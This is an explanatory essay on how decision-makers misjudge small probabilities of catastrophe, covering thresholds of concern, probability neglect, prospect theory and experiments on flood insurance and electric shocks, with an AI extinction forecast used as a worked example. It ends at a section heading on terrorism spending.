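# How Decision-Makers Treat Small Probabilities of Catastrophe

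## Small probabilities, large losses and two ways of misjudging them

The failure of a large dam, an asteroid strike and a nuclear war begun by mistake are all very unlikely in any one year, but any of them would be ruinous. Governments, firms and households have to decide how much to spend on preventing such disasters, usually with no recent example to learn from. Psychologists and economists have studied these decisions since at least the 1970s, and much of what they found concerns how badly people handle small probabilities.

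*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. A treasury official and a security adviser could both accept this figure and still misjudge the risk. The official might treat 3% as close to nothing and take no action. The adviser might think only of the worst case and back any measure that might prevent it, with little regard for its downsides. If neither would respond differently to a forecast of 0.03%, a hundredth as large, then neither is using the probability to decide.

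The treasury official is rounding to zero, which means acting as if a small but real probability were nil. This habit often comes from a threshold of concern, a probability below which a person treats a risk as if it could not happen. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, proposed such a threshold to explain why people in their laboratory insured more readily against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, give the later formal version, in which a person unconsciously sets a level p* and, if the perceived probability p does not exceed it, treats p as zero and sees no need for protection. The level differs a good deal between people. Roughly four-fifths of the 982 Dutch homeowners in Robinson and Botzen's analysis would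 still pay something for flood insurance at a chance of 1 in 10,000.

The security adviser shows probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad or vivid an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who named the phenomenon, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion drives out attention to the odds. He was writing after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans had stopped flying, and his main evidence was an experiment with imagined electric shocks. He thinks large differences in probability still move frightened people, but much less than standard theory would predict. Sunstein also applies the term to people who treat a real risk as nonexistent, but it is clearer to keep it for the fearful reaction, because a remedy for one error can easily make the other worse. A vivid picture of the disaster, for example, might make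 the treasury official take the risk seriously, but it could also make the security adviser pay even less attention to the odds.

Both errors occur in the same populations. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on rare, high-stakes choices, reports that individuals and firms often treat the chance of a terrible loss as zero or close to it, but that people sometimes take precautions out of a visceral response to the mere existence of a risk. Sunstein reconciles the two findings by suggesting that people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" without asking how likely the harm is. A news story can then move a risk from one category to the other even though the odds have not changed. Someone who sorts this way will usually put a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the same category. If the person's threshold lies between those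 two figures, the difference registers, but only as a switch from no concern to full concern.

### Expected loss

The simplest way to account for the difference between small probabilities is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a flood would do $200 million of damage to a town, and a barrier costing $500,000 a year would prevent all of it. If the chance of the flood is 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year and the barrier is a bargain. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year and the barrier is a waste of money. The barrier is worth its cost if the annual chance of a flood is above 1 in 400.

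A town council that rounds small probabilities to zero builds nothing in either case, while a council prone to probability neglect builds in both. Each therefore makes the right decision in one of the two cases by luck, and cannot tell from the outcome that its method is at fault.

Expected loss is only a starting point for judging how much to spend on avoiding a risk. A household that a flood would bankrupt has good reason to pay more than the expected loss for insurance, and economists don't call that a mistake. In Sunstein's example, a person might sensibly pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, although the expected loss is only 90 cents. But something has gone wrong if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $900, because caution can't justify paying the same amount to remove a risk that is a hundred times smaller.

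### How people weight a small chance

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of what people do instead of this multiplication. Under the theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which measures how much the chance of that outcome counts in the choice. A weighting function converts stated probabilities into these weights. Someone who calculated expected values would give a chance of 1 in 1,000 a weight of 0.001, but most people seem to give it more.

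Kahneman and Tversky offered 72 people a choice between losing 5 for certain and taking a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 either way, and 83% chose the certain loss. Kahneman and Tversky had other evidence that losses grow less painful per unit as they get larger, so that losing 5,000 feels less than a thousand times as bad as losing 5. If so, people should have preferred the gamble unless they gave its probability a weight greater than 0.001. The respondents knew the odds, so they were overweighting the chance of the loss, giving a correctly stated probability too much influence, rather than overestimating it. Outside the laboratory, a person can overestimate a probability and overweight it at the same time.

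Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later measured the function in more detail. They recruited 25 graduate students, put each of them through three one-hour sessions of choices, and worked out which certain loss or gain each student found equivalent to a given gamble. The median student regarded a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, three and a half times the expected loss of $4. To answers of this kind they fitted the curve

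w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) its weight, and δ a number that sets how far the curve bends. At δ = 1 the weight equals the probability. The median value was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With δ at 0.69, a 5% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.11, a 10% chance about 0.17, a 50% chance about 0.45 and a 95% chance about 0.85. So the curve rises steeply near zero, runs rather flat through the middle and steepens again near certainty. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the steepness with a thought experiment from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Most people forced to play Russian roulette would pay more to have the only bullet removed than to have four bullets reduced to three, though either purchase cuts the chance of death by one-sixth.

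The evidence for the weighting curve is thin at the low probabilities typical of catastrophes, so the curve does not establish that people exaggerate these risks, or that probability neglect is therefore the error to worry about. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the lowest probability they gave the students was 1%. If the curve is extended downwards, the weights at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are about 0.040 and 0.0017, so a hundredfold difference in probability becomes a roughly 23-fold difference in weight. This is already a serious loss of sensitivity, and actual behaviour at such odds may be much less regular than the formula implies.

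Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". In their account, people simplify a choice before they evaluate it, and may discard a very unlikely outcome at that stage. If they keep the outcome, there may be a limit to how small a weight they can give it, so it counts for more than it should. They repeated the warning in 1992. An average can hide this split. If half of a group ignores a risk and the other half gives it three times its proper weight, the group appears to overweight it by 50%, although no member overweights it by that amount.

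How people learn the odds also affects how much weight they give them. The experiments behind the curve told participants the probabilities. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites later research in which people learned the odds from experience, as residents of a flood plain do, and tended to give rare events too little weight. Prospect theory therefore allows for both errors and does not predict which one a given official will make about a given danger.

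### Converting between time horizons

Whether a probability looks small also depends on the period it covers. If the chance of a disaster is p in each year, the chance of escaping it for one year is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping it for n years running is (1 − p)^n. The chance P of at least one disaster in n years is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) converts the probability P of at least one event in n years back to an annual probability p. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house on that flood plain has a 26% chance of at least one flood, as the US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. Chaudhry and colleagues express the same risk as a daily probability of about 0.0027%, which few people would consider.

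| Risk as stated | Per year | Over four years | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% | 3.9% | 26% |
| 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 4.1% | 27% |
| 26% over 200 years | 0.15% | 0.60% | 4.4% |
| 5% over 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 0.07% | 0.28% | 2.1% |
| 3% over 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 0.04% | 0.16% | 1.2% |

The bottom row is the forecast that the two officials read, counted from 2026. Over a four-year term of office, it comes to roughly 1 in 600. An official whose threshold of concern was 1% would take the original forecast seriously but dismiss the four-year figure, though the underlying risk is the same. People rarely do this conversion themselves. Chaudhry and colleagues cite many studies in which people underestimated how a repeated risk builds up, and Kunreuther and colleagues list short time horizons among the most common failings in high-stakes decisions. The period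 ought to suit the decision. Four years suits an official who wants to know how likely disaster is during this term, but it is too short for judging a safeguard that will last for decades.

All of these conversions assume that the risk is the same every year. That is a reasonable approximation for river floods, but it may be badly wrong for AI, because the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet and on what precautions are in place by then. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% by 2100 but at only 0.01% by 2030. A constant yearly risk would have implied about 0.22% by 2030, roughly twenty times their figure, so they evidently expected most of the danger to come later. Somebody who expected it sooner could assign nearly all of the 3% to the next few years, and the four-year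 figure would then be close to 3% instead of 0.16%.

### Four views of the problem

Writers on these decisions take one or more of four views. The first is that people wrongly treat small chances as zero, and so prepare too little for disasters. The second, opposing view is that fear makes people neglect likelihood, so the public and its representatives spend heavily on frightening dangers and too little on larger, less frightening ones. The third is that ignoring some small chances is reasonable, since nobody can attend to everything. Sunstein accepts this for individuals but not for regulators, who typically deal with risks to large populations. The fourth is that a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to act on, because if the loss is large enough, even a chance of a few percent, or much less, justifies considerable expense.

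The claims about rounding and about fear describe behaviour, and each could be true of different people, or of the same person before and after a disaster. Their holders disagree about which error is more common among decision-makers, whether officials avoid it better than the public does, and whether a long quiet spell is evidence of safety or merely good luck. The other two views concern what people ought to do. Their holders disagree about whether a risk can be too improbable to deserve any attention, and whether an estimate such as the 3% for AI, which can't be checked against any record of past extinctions, is sound enough to use in an expected-loss calculation. The answers also matter for judging behaviour, because an official who does nothing about a forecast of 3% may be rounding it to zero, or may have concluded that the forecasters don't know.

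## The view that small probabilities are treated as zero

In 1968 the US government set up a national flood insurance programme and sold cover on existing houses for well below what the risk warranted. Few homeowners bought it, so five years later Congress made it a condition of federally backed mortgages. *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2015) recounts this history. In the 1970s Kunreuther, an economist, and the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed that many homeowners never compared the premium with the risk because they had already dismissed a flood as too unlikely to think about. If that is right, cutting the price does little to increase sales. The size of the possible damage makes no difference either, since someone who treats the chance of a flood as zero gets an expected loss of zero.

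Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues describe the research behind this idea, in which project staff interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured, and 1,000 more in earthquake areas. Interviews could not show exactly what odds a homeowner was acting on, so Slovic's group also ran experiments in which everyone knew the odds.

### The urn experiments

Participants imagined six urns that each held 1,000 balls. They would lose points if they drew a blue ball but not if they drew a red one. The first urn held one blue ball, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. The last held 250 blue balls, and drawing one meant losing only 4 points. The other four urns fell in between. The expected loss was 1 point for every urn, and the premium for insuring against each was also 1 point. A cautious person would insure first against losing 1,000 points, but the participants as a group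 bought the most insurance against the likely small losses.

Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations, convex utility over losses and the threshold of concern. With convex utility, as in prospect theory, each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points seems better than paying the premium for certain. Someone with convex utility would still pay something to remove the risk, though less than the expected loss, whereas someone whose threshold is higher than the probability would pay nothing. Convex utility fits badly with the insurance that people did buy, because it implies that they should refuse insurance at this price for all six urns, including the one with 250 blue balls.

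Later experimenters had trouble getting the same result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities but stated them as losses per thousand and expressed the losses in money. The premium again equalled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 urns (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
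|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 250 in 1,000 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil's students preferred to insure against the rare large losses. Theil also reviews two earlier attempts. In 1980, Hershey and Schoemaker found the opposite of the 1977 pattern. In 1994, Loubergé and Outreville found that people favoured insuring against rare large losses when the questions came one at a time and in mixed order, but showed no clear preference when the questions came as a group. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009), in *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses*, also found that people bought more insurance against the less likely losses. Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment chose the certain loss over a gamble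 that matches the first urn with the losses multiplied by five.

Theil pooled the choices of 491 people from three of these studies and concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of how Slovic's group had presented probabilities and losses. His data are better evidence that the preference does not always appear than that presentation caused it. Only the 1977 group played for points, and only Theil's own students read the odds as losses per thousand, so he could not separate the effect of either format from other differences between the groups, such as language and instructions. Still, the threshold view cannot rest on the urn experiments, because which losses people insure against, on average, varies too much from one experiment to the next.

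The view that people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero doesn't have to rest on averages. It is about individuals, and an average can hide a split between people who ignore a small chance and people who exaggerate it. A cluster of people who put no value at all on protection would count in favour of a threshold. A yes-or-no choice at a fixed premium can't reveal such a cluster, because someone who turns down insurance at 1 point might have paid half a point.

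### Bids of nothing and bids far above the expected loss

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money, over many rounds, for insurance against a fixed loss of $4. The probability of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents, the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding zero and others bidding much more than 4 cents.

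A person might bid zero to insure against a risk whose expected loss is 4 cents because 4 cents isn't worth thinking about. McClelland and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the chance was still 1% but the loss was $40. The split appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds. Its persistence is less surprising given that someone who faces a 1% chance fifty times has a 61% chance of never suffering the loss, and so learns little about whether insurance was worth having. An expected loss of 40 cents is also small, but the experiment makes it harder to attribute the zero bids to confusion in the first few rounds.

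Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used much larger stakes, again in real money, and much smaller probabilities. They told some participants the exact odds and left the odds ambiguous for others. Many people in both groups would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Ambiguity reduced the number who would pay nothing and raised what the rest would pay. When the experimenters made the ambiguous probability a thousand times larger, willingness to pay hardly changed.

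This last result is one of the clearest cases in the literature of people not using a probability. Participants who calculated the expected loss would have raised their price a thousandfold. But the result does not specifically support the threshold view. Those who paid nothing may have rounded both probabilities to zero, but those who paid a lot also ignored the difference, and they were not treating the chance as zero. Ambiguity may also have contributed, because participants who didn't trust the odds had some reason not to respond to them fully.

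Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, an earlier working paper on a high-stakes experiment, found that whether someone paid nothing or far too much was unrelated to their probability judgments but did depend on how concerned they were. This conflicts with the simplest threshold model, in which people who pay nothing do so because they think the loss less likely than others do. In the 2012 paper, too, worry affected what people would pay much more than subjective probability did.

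The threshold model can account for this if worry affects the threshold itself. If two people both put the chance of a flood at 1 in 5,000, that chance could be above the threshold of the one who worries and below the other's. Robinson and Botzen's data fit this version: Dutch homeowners who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, would start paying at lower probabilities. But then the low probability is only part of the reason why the unworried person does nothing, and the model is of little use for predicting who will ignore a risk without a measure of how worried they are. Probability may also affect people's decisions partly through worry. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about a range of dangers. Worry largely explained how much action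 a person wanted, but people's probability judgments had a large effect on how much they worried. In a later abstract, Robinson and Botzen (2019) still wrote that little is known about why people place either a high or a very low value on reducing such risks.

Some people belong to neither of the two extreme groups. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events* reports an online experiment in which people decided each period whether to insure against a hurricane. Participants knew the probability and size of the loss, and that neither would change. The choices of 63% were consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic model of a person who weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Those people may not have weighed anything, because a rule such as "always insure" can also produce consistent choices. But the result does suggest that only a minority round small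 probabilities to zero when the odds are clear and stable, which they seldom are for real disasters.

### What uninsured homeowners can reveal

Field evidence for this view includes how few people insure against disasters. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York City in 2012, killing 43 people and doing about $19 billion of damage, only 20% of households in the flooded area had flood insurance. Kunreuther adds that about 10% of homeowners in earthquake-prone parts of California had earthquake insurance in 2015.

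An uninsured house is not by itself evidence of a threshold, because the owner may not know about the risk, may lack the money, or may expect the government to pay for repairs. A government that wanted more people to insure would need to respond differently to each of these reasons.

Ignorance is the hardest explanation to rule out. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, reviewed the 1970s interviews and reported that many homeowners were misinformed about the insurance available, its terms and the odds of damage. Some of them may have chosen sensibly given what they believed. A threshold can also cause ignorance, because people who already think a danger is remote have little reason to look up the odds. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, treat the effort of finding out as the threshold itself, which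 would make it reasonable to ignore some risks to save effort.

Lack of money must have stopped some households from buying insurance, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of a heavily subsidised programme. In the Californian counties affected by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, 22.4% of homes had earthquake insurance just before it and 36.6% had it four years later. Most of the new buyers could presumably have afforded a policy earlier. Slovic and colleagues were surprised to learn that most of the homeowners in the survey expected no federal aid after a disaster. Most seemed not to have considered how they would recover, which one would expect of people who had dismissed the disaster itself but not of people who were relying on a bailout.

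A single experiment can exclude all three explanations, and the Dutch study nearly does. According to the Wharton Risk Center's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2018), 1,041 homeowners imagined buying a €240,000 house in a flood-prone area. They then stated the most they would pay for insurance against €60,000 of damage at each of nine probabilities. They were told the odds and asked to assume that the government would not compensate them and that they had €60,000 in the bank. At the lowest probability, 1 in 10,000, the expected loss was €6, and homeowners could offer as little as €1.

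Someone who multiplies the probability by the loss would offer about €6 at 1 in 10,000 and about €60 at 1 in 1,000, or rather more if cautious. Someone whose threshold lies between the two would offer nothing at 1 in 10,000 and a substantial sum at 1 in 1,000. Robinson and Botzen inferred each person's threshold from the lowest probability at which that person would pay anything. By this measure, about 200 people had a threshold of 1 in 10,000 or higher. Another 59 refused to pay at any of the nine probabilities, and Robinson and Botzen excluded them, reasoning that such people would probably pay only if a flood were certain. If they are included, a quarter of the homeowners put no value on protection against a 1-in-10,000 flood.

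Income had no relation to the threshold, although richer people's maximum offers were higher, so the threshold did not reflect inability to pay. But the answers were noisy. Nearly half of the homeowners offered more, at least once, to insure against a smaller risk than against a larger one, so some of the apparent thresholds may be mistakes. A person might also decline to spend effort on a €6 risk without believing, even unconsciously, that it was zero. And the method can't detect thresholds below 1 in 10,000, though many catastrophes are less likely than that.

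Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City and asked them directly whether they thought the chance of a flood was too low to be concerned about. The researchers knew of no earlier test of the threshold idea on field data. Homeowners who answered yes were less aware of living in a flood-prone area and gave lower estimates of both the probability of a flood and the damage it would do. The link with lower probability estimates is close to true by definition, since people who call a probability too low to worry about will tend to give a low figure for it.

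Botzen and colleagues compared the homeowners' estimates with a model built from 549 simulated storm surges and found that most homeowners overestimated the probability of a flood and underestimated the damage. This is a problem for the threshold view, because people who believe that a flood would do little harm can decline insurance without treating its probability as zero. Kunreuther's 2015 article cites research by Botzen and colleagues for the claim that New Yorkers underestimate the likelihood of flood damage, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

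The survey does not rule out the threshold view, because people can overestimate a small chance and still consider it too small to act on. It also took place six months after Sandy, according to the Wharton Risk Center's *Understanding Individual Flood Risk Perceptions and Flood Insurance Choices* (2014), so respondents' estimates may have been much higher than when they went into the storm uninsured. But the survey does show that inaction alone is weak evidence of a threshold. Similarly, an official who ignores a warning may have accepted the probability but misjudged the size of the loss.

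### From households to firms and governments

All of this evidence concerns people who could lose at most a house, and often only a few dollars or imaginary points. A minister or a chief executive has far more at stake and has analysts to calculate expected losses, so one might expect them to take a 1% chance of disaster seriously even if homeowners don't.

Larger stakes have not eliminated zero bids so far. The split in McClelland and colleagues' experiment persisted when the loss was ten times as large, and Schade and colleagues found it again with stakes that were large by laboratory standards. Kunreuther and colleagues say their 2002 review is mainly about individuals, but they believe most of its lessons "carry over to collective decisions" in firms, non-profit bodies and government. They argue that governments are no better or worse than the combined biases of the people in them. They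 report that before the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, chemical companies had judged such an accident too unlikely to attend to. They also cite an experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber on risky managerial decisions, in which only 22% of participants asked for any information about probabilities.

The last claim matters most here, but the support for it is thin. The examples of legislation are the failures to legislate on global warming and on terrorism, which cost and political disagreement explain at least as well as rounding small probabilities to zero. Bhopal was chosen after the fact. A very unlikely accident can still happen, so one would also need to know how the industry treated equally improbable accidents that never occurred.

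Insurers make a better test because they price unlikely losses for a living. Kunreuther points out that before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in their standard commercial policies without charging for it, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Chicago's O'Hare airport had $750 million of terrorism cover for $125,000 a year, or $1 for every $6,000 of cover. After the attacks, insurers offered the airport only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, or $1 for every $22. Read as an estimate of risk, the second price implies an attack on that scale at O'Hare about once every 22 years. Some of the increase must reflect the withdrawal of the reinsurers who had shared the largest losses, rather than a higher estimate of the risk. Even so, the price of each dollar of cover rose about 276-fold,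 and it is difficult to believe that insurers carefully estimated the probability both times.

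## The view that fear of the outcome crowds out its likelihood

The rise in the price of O'Hare's terrorism cover also fits the opposite error. After the attacks, insurers may have pictured another one and charged whatever would make them feel safe, considering the odds as little as they had when they charged nothing. Sunstein thinks people often react this way to a frightening event, and that the political effects matter most, because frightened voters demand protection from dangers that will almost certainly never harm them.

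Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall examples. Someone who sees footage of a plane crash and concludes that crashes are common has misjudged the probability, and accurate figures might help. They will probably make little difference to someone who already accepts that crashes are extremely rare but still refuses to fly, because that person is ignoring the probability. Sunstein admits that the two are usually hard to tell apart outside the laboratory, which weakens most of his political examples as evidence of probability neglect.

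### How a feeling can displace a probability

Standard theories of choice treat feelings as a by-product of weighing outcomes by their probabilities. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that feelings also drive behaviour directly, and Sunstein draws on this account.

On this view, a person who learns of a danger estimates its likelihood and severity and also has an immediate emotional reaction, such as dread. The estimate depends mainly on the probability and size of the harm, while the feeling depends more on how vividly the person can imagine the outcome, how soon it might come and whether they have been through anything similar. The feeling can therefore be out of proportion to the estimate, as in people who are terrified of plane crashes but relaxed about car accidents, which are more likely. When this happens, people often act on the feeling.

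Sunstein's thesis depends on the claim that feelings respond only weakly to probability. One reason might be that people picture a disaster the same way whether its chance is 1% or 99%. He cites experiments in which participants waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock. They showed stronger physical reactions if they expected a more intense shock, but not if the shock was more likely. In a related study, the prices people would pay for risky investments varied with the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry hardly did. People can therefore feel the same about two risks and still treat them differently, so evidence about feelings alone can't show that frightened people ignore probability when they act.

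The claim also fits poorly with the survey by Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, in which people's probability judgments had a large effect on how much they worried. Both findings could be right, because the survey asked people for their own estimates, and already being worried about a danger may lead someone to estimate a higher probability.

Loewenstein and colleagues think fear can be useful as well as harmful. In a card game they describe, two decks offered large prizes and occasional huge losses, and two safer decks paid less. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who had no bodily reaction before a risky draw, kept going back to the risky decks and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. But the risky decks lost money on average, and the researchers point out that these patients would have beaten everyone else if those decks had been made profitable.

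### Electric shocks and a film star's kiss

Rottenstreich and Hsee reported the best-known experiment on probability neglect in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some people to imagine an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one with a chance of a $20 penalty. Both groups said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

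| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a $20 penalty | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The payment to avoid the penalty rose eighteenfold, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than 50%. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports in a footnote that people would pay $19.86 to avoid a certain shock. They therefore considered the shock about as bad as losing $20, and a difference in severity can't explain why they would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty.

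The $19.86 figure also suggests that people did not simply ignore the probability. Raising the chance of a shock from 1% to 99% added $3 to the median payment, but the last percentage point added nearly $10. Participants seem to have distinguished a possible shock from a certain one while paying little attention to differences in between. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* therefore proposes that prospect theory's weighting curve bends more sharply when the outcome provokes strong emotion.

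In another experiment in the same paper, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting whichever they chose, 70% did, as one would expect if emotion made people overlook long odds. But Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and did not find the effect. When the prize was certain, 51% chose the kiss, and when it was unlikely, 47% did, a small difference in the opposite direction. They didn't repeat the shock experiment, and hope for a kiss may work differently from fear of pain, but the failure still weakens the general theory. FORRT's page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, part of a public record of replications, lists no other attempt.

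Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran their own shock study with 70 Harvard law students. Each student named the lowest payment they would accept, some for a certain shock and others for a 1% chance of one. The experiment would go ahead if the experimenters' offer was higher, which gave the students a financial reason to answer honestly. For a shock straight after class, the median price was $50 in both cases. For a shock a year later, it was $100 for the certain shock and $50 for the 1% chance, but this difference was far from statistically significant.

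The groups had only 12 to 23 students each, and a few enormous demands pulled the average prices into the hundreds of dollars. A student might also want $50 to take part in any unpleasant experiment, whatever the odds. More importantly, no group faced losing money instead of a shock, so the study cannot show that emotion caused the insensitivity. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expected a year of anxious waiting to raise the price and make people even less sensitive to probability, but it did neither, which counts against that explanation.

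### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein's arsenic experiment tested emotion more directly, because he varied the description of the harm separately from its probability. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 from arsenic in their drinking water. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard in 2008.

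| Students and description | Mean payment at 1 in 1,000,000 (median) | Mean payment at 1 in 100,000 (median) | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $212 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 |

Someone who calculated the expected loss would pay about ten times as much to remove the larger risk as the smaller one. A more horrible cancer would justify a higher payment at both probabilities but not change that ratio. No group's payments came close to a tenfold difference, even with the plain description.

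It is much less clear whether the vivid description made people less sensitive to probability. In Chicago, the ratio of the mean payment for the larger risk to that for the smaller fell from 2.7 to 1.8, but Sunstein reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The larger risk added $123 to the mean payment with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one, so the dollar effect was nearly the same. The vivid wording seems to have added roughly $50 or $60 to what students would pay for either risk, with little effect on their response to probability. The Harvard result supports Sunstein better. The larger risk added $182 with the plain description, which was highly significant, but only $38 with the vivid one, which was not significant. However, only 28 Harvard students read the vivid description, and they had to choose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more",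 so a few answers could have changed the result considerably.

### Unfamiliar numbers

Many people have no sense of how 1 in 100,000 differs from 1 in 1,000,000, so they may ignore the difference even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and co-authors in which people would pay about the same for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one figure, so they had nothing to compare it with.

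Sunstein also describes studies in which people compared several risks and still gave too little weight to differences in probability. In one, over 40% of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in the chance of death. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

These results suggest that much of what looks like fear overriding likelihood is a general difficulty with small numbers. That difficulty explains why even the students who read the plain description of cancer showed far less than a tenfold difference. It can't explain the first shock experiment, because almost everyone understands the difference between 1% and 99%, and people facing a $20 penalty responded to it. That experiment is therefore the best evidence that emotion itself matters, but it relies on a single set of hypothetical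 answers.

### Love Canal, Alar and anthrax

Sunstein believes the same reaction helps explain a good deal of legislation, though he says he cannot demonstrate this rigorously. One of his cases is Love Canal, an abandoned hazardous waste site in New York State whose neighbours feared it was making them ill. The local health department published controlled studies that found little evidence of harm, but residents remained frightened, and one account says the numbers "had no meaning" to them. Congress later passed a law on abandoned waste sites, and Sunstein thinks it did so without carefully considering how likely the sites were to harm anyone.

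The episode shows that official figures may fail to calm people. But residents who distrusted the health department had a reason to reject its figures, which is different from accepting them and then ignoring them. They also had someone to blame. A legislator might support cleaning up such sites because companies should not leave poison near houses, even if the poison will probably harm nobody.

The public demanded action on Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, after a campaign linked it to cancer in children. The Environmental Protection Agency pointed out that the probability of cancer was low, but this had little effect on the public. Parents could have believed the agency and still stopped buying the apples. Other fruit costs about the same, so an individual family's break-even probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost, was close to zero. It would be much higher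 for a national ban that imposed large losses on growers.

The public may also have settled on a higher probability than the agency did. Sunstein cites an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which people heard conflicting estimates of a risk from government and industry and gave more weight to the higher one, whichever side it came from. If this is a bias, it is in how people estimate the probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein themselves treat the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a misperception of the risk. They blame the accident for halting the construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years, although a presidential commission expected it to cause less than one case of cancer.

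The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed only a handful of people, but the government spent heavily on protection and many institutions told their staff to take extraordinary care with the mail. Sunstein calls the response disproportionate but concedes that extensive precautions may have been justified, because nobody knew how likely further attacks were. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that the precautions may look excessive only in hindsight, since a larger conspiracy could have existed. They think the pattern across dozens of cases is more convincing than any single case. But they chose those cases as examples of overreaction, so we can't tell from them how often governments respond to frightening dangers in proportion, or do too little.

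### Whether spending on terrorism was out of proportion

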